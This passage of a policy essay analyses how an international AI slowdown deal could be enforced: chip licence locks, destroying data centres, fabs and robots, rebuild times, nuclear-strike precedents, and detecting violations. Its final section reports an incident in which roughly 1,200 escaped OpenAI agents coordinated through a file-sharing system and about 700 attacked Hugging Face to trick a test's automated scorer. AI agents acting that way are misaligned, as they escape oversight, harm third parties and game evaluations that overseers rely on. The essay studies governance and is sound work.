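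Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such rules, and its industry's technical objections have not always held up. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. By the end of November Nvidia was imposing tracking on some of its own customers. This is a reason to doubt claims that a licence check is impossible, but it does not show whether one would be secure.

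### Chips without the lock

Withholding continue messages stops only chips that need them to run. Plan A can tolerate this limit for chips that predate the deal, because it would leave that much compute in place anyway. A delay in adding the lock to new chips would be a bigger problem. Davidson reports that the AI Futures Project assumes the world's compute will grow about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year in the early 2030s. If the lock reached the factories a year late, the unlocked chips made during that year would have about four times the capacity of everything that existed before the deal. Withholding messages could not then restore the old balance, so the parties would need another way to stop those chips.

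Smuggled chips are also likely to escape being disabled or destroyed. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Many of these chips will be obsolete by the time a deal is signed, but smugglers could use the same routes for newer ones.

### What the strikes in the Gulf did

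In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the sites went offline and that banking and payment services were among those affected. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that Reuters called the attack the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

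AWS badly underestimated how long repairs would take. It first said that restoring power and connections would take "at least a day", then stopped giving estimates (EnterpriseAM, *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*). On April 30 it said full restoration would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). Its status page then still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). However, AWS told customers that some of their work in the damaged Emirati region was running normally (statement quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

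In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its three availability zones (AZs, each a cluster of one or more data centres) in the Emirates. It explained that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Business Standard, *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers who had kept data only in the lost facilities could not get it back.

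The damage was uneven. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will 'take several months'* identifies the two Emirati zones that drones hit directly. AWS gave up on one of them in September. Six months after the strike, it was still working to recover customers' systems in the other.

After the first damage in March, AWS began advising customers in its Bahrain region to move to other regions. Most had done so before a second zone failed in April and made the whole region unavailable. A violator of an AI agreement could also use a delay of a few weeks to move its models and staff, so strikes meant to stop a project would have to hit all of its sites at nearly the same time.

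These figures are not an upper limit, since Iran was fighting a wider war and a major power that set out to wreck particular buildings would presumably do more damage. The sites also provided general cloud services, and reports of outages don't show how many chips survived. An owner may be able to salvage chips from a building that has lost its power supply.

Accidents show the same mixture of sudden loss and slow recovery. In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed a data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud and damaged another next to it. Some customers without backups elsewhere permanently lost their data. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed a civil servants' shared drive that had no off-site backup. Data that had been copied to distant sites survived both fires.

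Data centres may become harder to destroy. After the Iranian attacks, the Emirates began revising plans for a large AI data-centre project, and Business Standard reports that the options include dispersed sites and underground, blast-resistant buildings. These precautions are sensible against Iran, but they would also weaken the threat behind a treaty's destruction clause. A treaty that relies on physical destruction would therefore have to limit how well the parties may protect their own data centres.

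### What destruction leaves behind

The customers in Bahrain who lost their data had kept it in one place, but a government that planned to break an agreement would keep copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. Davidson expects a defector to keep sending out its latest weights and algorithmic discoveries as soon as it starts cheating. If it does, even an instant strike would come too late to destroy them. Monitors would have to prevent the copying, which is a different task from removing the chips.

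Copied weights are useless without chips to run them, but the violator would probably have some, because Plan A leaves each side its chips in cold storage. After MACD, the violator could switch these on and run a model it had trained on a hundred times as much compute.

Other chips may be out of reach because they belong to someone else. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies already rent computing power from overseas data centres. A Commerce Department rule in November 2026 took a first step towards blocking Chinese access to the large clusters that can train advanced models, and Congress is considering a law on such remote access. Without enforcement like this, a violator could lose its own data centres and continue in someone else's. Smaller holdings matter less, since Kokotajlo estimates that large data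 centres hold about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress. Even a perfect strike against them could therefore remove roughly that share at most.

The staff would presumably survive too. They would remember which methods worked and which experiments failed, so a second attempt could need less compute than the first.

### Delay and defended data centres

Davidson's second challenge to Plan A is destroying the compute quickly. This is hard because a defector would have planned how to use even a few days' delay. It could be ready to disrupt its rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend the data centres. If it had also disabled the locks in its chips, both of Plan A's methods would fail.

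The two methods would tend to fail together, which seriously weakens the case that using both makes the threat reliable. Suppose the locks fail 10 percent of the time and the seizure or strike fails 20 percent of the time. Both would fail only 2 percent of the time if the failures were independent, but the actual rate would be higher because a government bold enough to break the agreement would prepare against both. It would also be more likely to go ahead if it thought those preparations had worked.

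Kokotajlo's expectation that staff would wreck their own chips to keep them from the enemy makes sense when capture is certain. But staff who knew that friendly troops were a few hours away would have good reason to keep the machines running and wait.

As a remedy, Davidson proposes keeping armed forces away. The United States would have no military presence near its data centres or the country that hosts them, and other countries would accept the same rule for theirs. Organising a defence would then take longer, and satellites could check for large deployments. However, "near" would be hard to define. If American data centres were in Mongolia, the rule would either have to cover the American bases in South Korea and Japan, which exist for reasons unrelated to AI, or leave those forces a few hours' flight away.

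Keeping troops away would do nothing about disabled locks or copied weights. Frequent tests of installed chips, licences that last hours and limits on outgoing data would address those problems more directly. Keeping troops away is most useful for ensuring that the slower, physical method is still possible if the locks fail.

### If 95 percent of the compute is gone

Suppose withholding messages stops 90 percent of a violator's chips, and strikes destroy half of the chips still running. The violator keeps 5 percent of its compute. If training time is inversely proportional to compute, the same training run now takes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as long.

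| Compute removed | Run takes | A 90-day run becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as long | 180 days |
| 90% | 10 times as long | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 20 times as long | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 100 times as long | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times as long | 250 years |

Raising the share removed from 90 to 95 percent adds about two and a half years to the run, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds about twenty years.

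The calculation assumes that the violator starts again from nothing. If it had saved a copy of the model halfway through the run, the remaining 45 days of work would take about two and a half years. If better algorithms doubled the effective computing power of its chips every year, and it could apply each improvement during the run, it could finish the full 90-day run in a little over two years. However, chips scattered across many sites work together poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model.

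An intelligence explosion would slow down less than a training run. Under the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb (ten times the compute gives five times the speed), losing 95 percent of the compute makes the explosion only about eight times slower. A two-week explosion in 2033 would take nearly four months, and one in 2040 would take just under five days instead of about 14 hours.

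## Destroying fabs and robots, and the time needed to rebuild

All of these delays would be shorter if the violator replaced the chips it lost. The length of the delay therefore depends on how many fabs and robots a destruction clause removes along with the data centres.

### How quickly working fabs replace lost chips

AI 2027 projects that the world's compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, multiplying by about 2.3 each year. At that pace, about 57 percent of the capacity in use at any moment (1 − 1 ÷ 2.3) is less than a year old. If every AI chip were destroyed and the fabs kept producing at the same rate, they would replace the lost capacity in less than two years. The violator would also need new data centres, but these can be built faster than fabs. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips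 in 122 days, by its own account.

The growth rates that Davidson takes from Plan A make the problem much worse. At the start of 2033, after compute has grown fivefold in a year, 80 percent of all capacity is less than a year old. Pre-deal compute is 1 percent of the total by then, so the world's fabs produce that much every four or five days. In 2040 compute grows more slowly, perhaps 1.6 times a year, but the stock is so large that the fabs could produce an amount equal to pre-deal compute in less than two and a half hours. A country with a fifth of the world's fabs could do it in about half a day.

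Because replacement would be this fast, Davidson argues in Forethought that MACD would have to extend to the fabs, the robots that could rebuild them, and therefore most of the physical economy. Davidson doubts any government would accept such widespread destruction.

The robots may not matter at first. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, describes the danger of rapid rebuilding as small at the start of the deal and growing over time. It suggests leaving limits on robots out of the main agreement and negotiating them a year or two later. So in the early years, a clause that covers only data centres and fabs might still cause a delay of years.

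### How long a fab takes to build

CSET's survey of about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 found that they took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Advanced fabs tend to take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022 and planned to open in 2025, but in 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031.

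Intel's delay was due more to money and demand than to construction, and a government in a hurry could build faster. At TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, builders worked around the clock and finished the building in about 20 months. Mass production began 32 months after construction started, but the chips were older and simpler than those used for AI.

An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars. Firstpost's *Elon Musk unveils ‘Terafab’ plan to build AI chips* cites media estimates of $20–25 billion for a fab that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build near Austin, Texas. TSMC once budgeted $65 billion for three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each.

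A shortage of lithography machines may delay rebuilding longer than a shortage of money. ASML recorded sales of 44 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2024, and customers have typically waited a year or more for delivery. The newest model then takes about 250 engineers six months to assemble on site. Replacing 100 EUV machines would take all of ASML's sales for more than two years at the 2024 rate. ASML could expand production, but its suppliers make some of the parts almost as slowly.

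ASML would also have to be willing to sell. It has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed the export. Refusing to sell replacements to a violator would lengthen the rebuild time without further destruction. This would probably work better against China than against the United States, since the Netherlands is an American ally and American companies make important parts of the machines.

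China has been preparing to do without ASML. SMIC makes AI chips on older lithography machines, at higher cost, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones. If the project succeeds, cutting off Dutch exports will add much less to China's rebuild time than it would now.

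A processor fab alone doesn't produce a finished AI chip. The processor needs stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a separate plant must join the memory to the processor. A drafter should count the memory and assembly plants as part of the supply chain, because a violator that kept its processor fabs but lost its memory supply could not finish many chips.

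With today's industry, replacing a lost fab would probably take two to four years if the suppliers still existed and would sell. If the violator also had to recreate the suppliers, a better guide is If Anyone Builds It, which estimates more than a decade for the whole supply chain. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that a hardware freeze would slow a later race because new compute "inherently takes a lot of time" to build. These estimates all apply to an economy in which people do the building.

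### A stopped fab is not a destroyed fab

Fabs are delicate, and small disturbances often stop them. Most come back within weeks or months.

| Event | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 (TSMC) | Some wafers lost | At least 70 percent of machines running within 10 hours |
| Contaminated materials in Japan, 2022 (Kioxia and Western Digital) | Large amounts of memory spoiled | About a month |
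| Power cut in Texas, 2021 (Samsung) | About 71,000 wafers affected | About six weeks |
| Fire at Naka, Japan, 2021 (Renesas) | Part of one clean room burned | A month to restart, about three months to regain full output |
| Earthquake at Naka, 2011 (Renesas) | Building and machines damaged | Nearly three months to restart, about six to regain full output |
| Fire at Nobeoka, Japan, 2020 (Asahi Kasei) | Plant burned for about three days | Owner turned to other companies' fabs |

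Only the Nobeoka fire shut a fab for much longer than half a year. Asahi Kasei had Renesas and others make chips in its place, and some makers of audio equipment had to redesign their products to do without the missing parts. In the other cases, most of the expensive machinery survived.

After the 2011 earthquake, Japanese carmakers that needed Renesas's chips sent up to 2,500 people a day to repair its Naka plant. A violator would lack that help, but a government trying to win a race to superintelligence could direct its own engineers to make the repairs. If a strike did only as much damage as the earthquake did at Naka, the violator might restart production within months. Finished chips would follow about three months later, because a wafer takes roughly that long to pass through an advanced fab.

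Governments could also shut fabs down and monitor them instead of destroying them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of 30-odd measures that governments could use to restrict AI. It gives its highest rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to verifiably shutting down fabs and to watching for the construction of new ones. Other countries could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Restricting equipment and materials gets a medium rating, and checking that new chips contain the required control mechanisms gets the lowest.

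These ratings support a plan that Barnett and colleagues call a Chip Production Moratorium. They consider it feasible because fabs are costly, large and fragile, and only dozens of advanced ones exist. Rival states would only need to verify that no fab was making new cutting-edge chips, which is easier than verifying what existing chips are computing. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips, if governments act before the world has built enough compute to develop it. That gets harder every year because AI compute keeps growing, and they cite forecasts of a hundredfold increase by 2030.

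MIRI's draft treaty is less strict. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It) lets members keep making chips under monitoring and sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another, but not to outsiders. One intended reason to join is that members can make chips without facing a "protective response" from other states. An outsider's fab could therefore become a target without the inspections that a member's fab would get first.

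Shutting down a fab by mistake also costs much less than destroying one by mistake. Samsung put the loss from its six-week shutdown in Texas at roughly $300 million. If a similar plant were mistakenly destroyed, its owner would lose years of production and billions of dollars. When the evidence of a violation is uncertain, a clause could require a supervised shutdown first and allow destruction only if the owner refuses.

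### Disabling lithography machines from a distance

A rival that could remotely disable a fab's lithography machines could stop the fab without a military strike, and a similar capability may already exist. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials of this, and the Dutch government had reportedly simulated an invasion to assess the risk. Both companies declined to comment.

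Nobody has publicly demonstrated the mechanism, and the reporting did not establish how long a machine would stay disabled. The machines also need frequent servicing and spare parts from ASML, so cutting these off would eventually stop them even without a switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the company's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Withdrawing this support is simple and hard for the fab's owner to prevent, but the owner could stockpile parts, and the fab might run for weeks or months before it failed.

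Under the arrangement in Taiwan, the machines' maker and present owner would disable them to keep an invader from using them. MACD would need a switch that worked against the owner's wishes, which is harder because the owner has years of access to the machine. Lithography machines are easier to monitor than chips, though, because there are hundreds of EUV machines and millions of AI chips, and ASML's engineers already work beside the machines.

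Governments have also considered having owners destroy their own plants. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examined a strategy of Taiwan threatening to destroy its own fabs to deter an invasion, and concluded that the threat had limited credibility. People who hope to keep or recover a valuable plant have a strong reason not to destroy it.

### How many robots there are, and how hard they would be to remove

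The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, more than 2 million of them in China. Most are arms bolted to one spot that repeat a programmed task. Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated 2025 shipments at about 13,000, most of them Chinese. Neither kind can replace the workers who build fabs.

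The AI Futures Project predicts that there would be billions of robots if governments adopted Plan A. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which the participating countries limit the growth of robots and compute to a factor of four a year, and the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, 17 times the number of industrial robots in the world at the end of 2024. The review calls the scenario's economic growth of a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 rather high, and estimates something more like 30 to 60 percent.

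A large fleet of robots would be much harder to destroy than a fab, which is a single enormous building that cannot be moved. Robots can work in thousands of places, and owners can move them, store them or strip them for parts. Many would belong to companies and households that had nothing to do with the violation. Any robots that survived could also help build replacements, which chips cannot do.

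If a share *s* of the robots survives and the fleet then grows by a factor of *g* each year, it returns to its old size after log(1/*s*) ÷ log(*g*) years.

| Share that survives | Fleet doubles each year | Fleet quadruples each year | Fleet grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |

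Plan A's factor of four is a legal cap, which would no longer apply after the deal collapsed. Growth might then be faster, or much slower if the strikes had also destroyed the robots' factories and power supply.

A violator could start building new fabs before it had rebuilt its whole robot fleet. At its busiest, TSMC's site in Arizona employed about 12,000 construction workers. If 1 percent of 80 million robots survived, and each could do the work of one person, those 800,000 robots could staff more than 60 such sites. Human workers would be available too. So destroying 99 percent of the robots in 2032 might not prevent a country from building the handful of fabs it needed most. A shortage of lithography machines and other specialised equipment would hold it back more than a shortage of labour.

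That weakens Davidson's argument for destroying the robots, at least until robots can also make the specialised equipment quickly. Destroying only the fabs and the factories that make their equipment might delay rebuilding for nearly as long, at a far lower cost. The agreement could require regular estimates of the rebuild time and add robots to the targets only if it fell below a set limit, such as two years. By the late 2030s, though, with billions of robots and AI systems as capable as the best human engineers, the equipment factories might take only months to replace.

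### Disabling robots remotely

Manufacturers can already disable some machines remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of it more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where they found it had been locked remotely. They were reportedly looking for specialists to undo the locks, and the machines still had value as spare parts.

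The locks kept the thieves from using the machines at first, which is all a theft lock needs to do. But there were only a few dozen machines, all from one maker, and the thieves had not prepared for the locks. Under a clause covering robots, locks would have to work on tens of millions of machines from many makers, even after a government had spent years studying them.

A machine can keep running after its operators lose contact with it. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The operators of about 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection, but the turbines kept generating electricity. A robot would have to be built to stop by default when it stopped receiving messages, as a chip with a licence lock does. If the robots worked in hospitals or on power lines, a stop after a false alarm could kill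 people, so they might need a longer grace period than data centres.

Shutting down data centres would stop robots that take their instructions from AI models there, but not robots with capable chips on board. Those chips would also be a reserve of compute. If each of 80 million robots carried a tenth of an H100's capacity, they would total 8 million H100-equivalents, close to the world's whole supply in March 2025. The chips would work together poorly over wireless links, but owners could remove them and put them in a data centre. The continue-message lock would therefore have to cover robot chips as well.

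### Exposed zones for industry

Plan A addresses the problem of dispersal with special economic zones within the rival's reach. According to Astral Codex Ten, all parties monitor these zones heavily, partly to prevent an economic arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Monitoring also makes it harder to use new medical technology to create a biological weapon.

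Confining robots to zones would turn millions of scattered targets into a few large ones, and inspectors could count the robots at the gates. But robots are useful largely because they can go where the work is. Kokotajlo describes people living in new apartment buildings built by robots. If robots leave the zones to build them, a violator can keep some robots outside when the crisis comes. If the buildings are inside the zones, destroying the robots would also kill residents.

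The parties would also have to agree on what a robot is. Driverless cars, drones and automated tractors all move and act on their own, and a country could reclassify whatever it wanted to keep outside the cap. RAND similarly found, on a narrower problem, no straightforward way for regulators to limit risky combinations of advanced AI and mobile, dexterous robots without holding back useful ones. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person cap would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had.

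Existing fabs are another difficulty because nobody can move them. TSMC's most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, well within China's reach, but attacking them would be an attack on Taiwan. Its Arizona fabs are on American soil, where a Chinese strike would carry the risk of war that putting fabs abroad is supposed to reduce. Only fabs built after the agreement could go into zones, so older ones would need supervised shutdown or some form of remote disabling.

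Exposed sites also create risks when nobody has cheated. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable sites can invite pre-emption, seizure, sabotage or rapid destruction in a false alarm. Friedman contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. Unlike a country whose missiles are safe in submarines, one with exposed factories may fear losing them if it waits to see whether a warning is real.

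The two sides might also recover at different speeds. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, lists many goods in which China leads the United States, including industrial and humanoid robots, machine tools and power plants. It warns that China could trigger MACD deliberately if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. On the earlier figures, the United States would have ten times as much compute in cold storage as China, but China might rebuild its factories sooner. Whether faster rebuilding outweighed the American advantage would depend on how long China needed to make its own advanced lithography machines.

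### How long attacks have delayed nuclear programmes

No state has destroyed another's fabs to slow its AI development. The closest evidence on how much delay such attacks cause comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, and it is mixed.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had started it up. Iraq never replaced the reactor, but historians disagree about how the raid affected its pursuit of a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid and began a secret, much better funded one afterwards, based on enriching uranium. Defenders of the raid answer that the reactor could have produced plutonium in the 1980s, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. The raid may have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make a bomb while making it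 more determined to find another way. The war and the inspections that followed ended the new programme.

In 2007, Israel attacked a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria had depended on North Korean help, and it did not rebuild.

Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 and early 2010. Some officials in the Obama administration estimated that the attack set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Others doubted the delay was that long, because Iran's output of enriched uranium continued to rise during 2010.

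In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz, the underground plant at Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated", but the estimates of the delay varied widely:

- A preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months.
- The Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years.
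- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

Some of these estimates measure different things. Running a few centrifuges again takes much less time than rebuilding an industry or making a weapon. The largest uncertainty was about the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which said by November that it could no longer verify where the uranium was. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the first strikes.

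### What carries over to fabs

A fab is more like the reactors in Iraq and Syria than the centrifuges at Natanz. It is large, expensive and dependent on foreign suppliers, and a country can't easily build a replacement in secret. Centrifuges are small machines that Iran makes itself and can install in a tunnel. Chips and robots are more like centrifuges, so destroying fabs should cause a longer and more predictable delay than destroying chips or robots.

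Like the missing uranium, trained models, stored chips and spare parts for lithography machines could survive an attack if the violator moved them to safety beforehand. A government expecting a strike would build up these stocks, and outsiders might not learn how large they were. If the violator had hidden enough chips to finish its project, destroying its fabs would be too late to stop it.

Osirak also suggests that rebuilding may be faster than peacetime construction times imply. A great power that had just lost its chip industry would probably treat rebuilding as a national emergency, with fewer permits to obtain and no need for the fab to make a profit. But a violator racing towards superintelligence might need a steady supply of chips for years, whereas Iraq and Iran needed to succeed only once to have a bomb.

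Other countries could also judge the delay more easily, because a ruined fab and the construction of its replacement are both visible from above. Fordow lies deep under a mountain, and intelligence agencies argued for months about conditions inside it. If rebuilding a fab takes three years, the other parties will probably see the work long before the first chip is made, so the clause has to specify whether they may strike again.

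## Defining a violation and detecting it in time

A new fab is visible from above, but most of what an AI slowdown would forbid happens inside computers, where a banned experiment can draw the same power as a permitted one. This makes it hard to choose what should trigger a destruction clause. Drafters could pick acts such as hiding chips or expelling inspectors, which are easy to observe but only loosely connected to the danger, or they could pick the danger itself, an intelligence explosion, which outsiders may not recognise until it is nearly over.

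### What could count as a violation

Keeping undeclared chips and expelling inspectors are fairly unambiguous violations. A cluster is either on the declared list or not, and a government can hardly deny expelling inspectors. But neither act endangers anyone by itself. A university might forget to register a small cluster, and a government might expel inspectors because it thinks they are spies.

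A limit on the size of training runs is almost as easy to check in a declared data centre, because inspectors can estimate the total operations from the number of chips and the length of the run. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would take about a month to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

The number of operations used to train a model is a weak guide to what it can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore have allowed most of a leading company's models that year. A much lower ceiling would catch more of them, but also many models that nobody fears.

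Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a trigger much closer to the danger. States would threaten sabotage over an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI helps people. This trigger is hard to define because companies will approach full autonomy gradually. If AI agents design and run every experiment and an employee approves each one with a click, the research is not fully autonomous, but it may be nearly as fast. Yet if drafters leave out "fully", some companies may be in violation on the day the treaty takes effect.

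The table applies these triggers to three cases.

| Trigger | Chinese firm advances continual learning | Hidden cluster | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | No | Yes, once found | No |
| Training run above a limit | Only if the run is large | Yes, if anyone learns of the run | No |
| Inspectors expelled | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion under way | Disputed | Probably not for years | No |

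### A research method that one government fears

In the example Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours, American officials have good reason to fear a Chinese firm's work on continual learning, because it would break many of the techniques then in use for keeping AI systems aligned with what people want. Detecting it is easy, since the firm's research is public and news of it spreads worldwide as soon as the work begins. But the governments disagree about whether it is too dangerous.

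Kokotajlo expects the United States to respond to this with tariffs, export controls or a diplomatic snub, because a threat to destroy China's compute over it might not be credible. Under his version of Plan A, a government destroys its rival's data centres when it fears the rival's research more than the loss of its own data centres. The advantage is that nobody has to list every dangerous method years ahead. But a company or government has to guess how frightened its rival is, much as it would under MAIM. It could also reach an intelligence explosion through a series of steps, none of them alarming enough to justify destruction.

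Plan A could be the basis for a more precise rule. As Forethought describes it, companies may study new algorithms if they publish them, and a consortium then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The violation could be using an algorithm before the consortium has approved it. Inspectors would then only need to establish what the firm ran and whether it had permission, although someone would still have to settle disputes over permission.

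### A hidden cluster

A large secret cluster, by contrast, has a fairly clear purpose but is hard to find. The AI Futures Project examined a scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station. It estimated how much power the project would need and how fast its research would go, and considered how the project would obtain smuggled chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the team's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips depends on both sides cooperating and on accurate customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project separately estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China carries out the diversion competently, starting a year before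 the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. Longer preparation or careless American enforcement would presumably raise the share.

Because detection must be "unambiguous", a project would still count as undetected even if American intelligence had photographs of a suspicious tunnel and a smuggler's testimony. MIRI's draft sets a lower standard, allowing states to act on "credible evidence", so they could attack some of these projects. How low the standard can safely go depends on how often it would lead to a mistaken strike.

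Estimates of past smuggling give some reason for caution about the AI Futures Project's expectation that investigators would miss only about 1.5 percent of compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. If the world's stock grew as AI 2027 projected, it was about 19 million H100-equivalents by then. Smugglers would have moved roughly 3.5 percent of that by the median estimate, and about 1.5 percent at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

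The comparison is not quite fair to Plan A, because a smuggled chip may be running in an ordinary commercial data centre that China would declare under a deal. Old chips also become a smaller share of the total as production grows. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be 0.3 percent of that. But if smugglers had kept their 3.5 percent share, they would have moved 7 million. The low estimates for a covert project therefore depend heavily on stopping smuggling well before the deal, not just on searching for chips afterwards.

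How soon the other parties must find a hidden cluster depends on what the cluster can do. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses about 100 million, or 200 times as many, for AI research. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, all that research compute working together would be about 40 times as fast as the covert project. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that the largest declared projects could do it in months or less.

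Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It would need less time if it stole algorithms or trained models from the declared projects, and Kokotajlo expects it to steal a lot. Investigators would probably still have years to find such a project, but they could have only days to detect a government misusing its declared data centres.

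### Agents that no government sent

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation and a separate one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had used an OpenAI file-sharing system as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how a hacking test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

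These agents were cheating on a test, not designing their successors, so even a clause aimed at intelligence explosions would not cover them. MAIM would not cover them either, because it concerns a state's bid for dominance. Yet loss of human control over capable AI is one of the main things a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

A drafter could treat such events as incidents, with their own set of duties. The company would have to stop the agents, preserve the records, and tell the other parties within a fixed time. Concealing an incident would be the violation. This seems much better than destroying a country's data centres because a company made a serious mistake, but the dates in Forlini's account show how hard it would be to set the deadline:

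- **July 8:** The main part of the attack began.
- **July 11–13:** The attack was at its height.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.
- **July 19:** An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI said so publicly.

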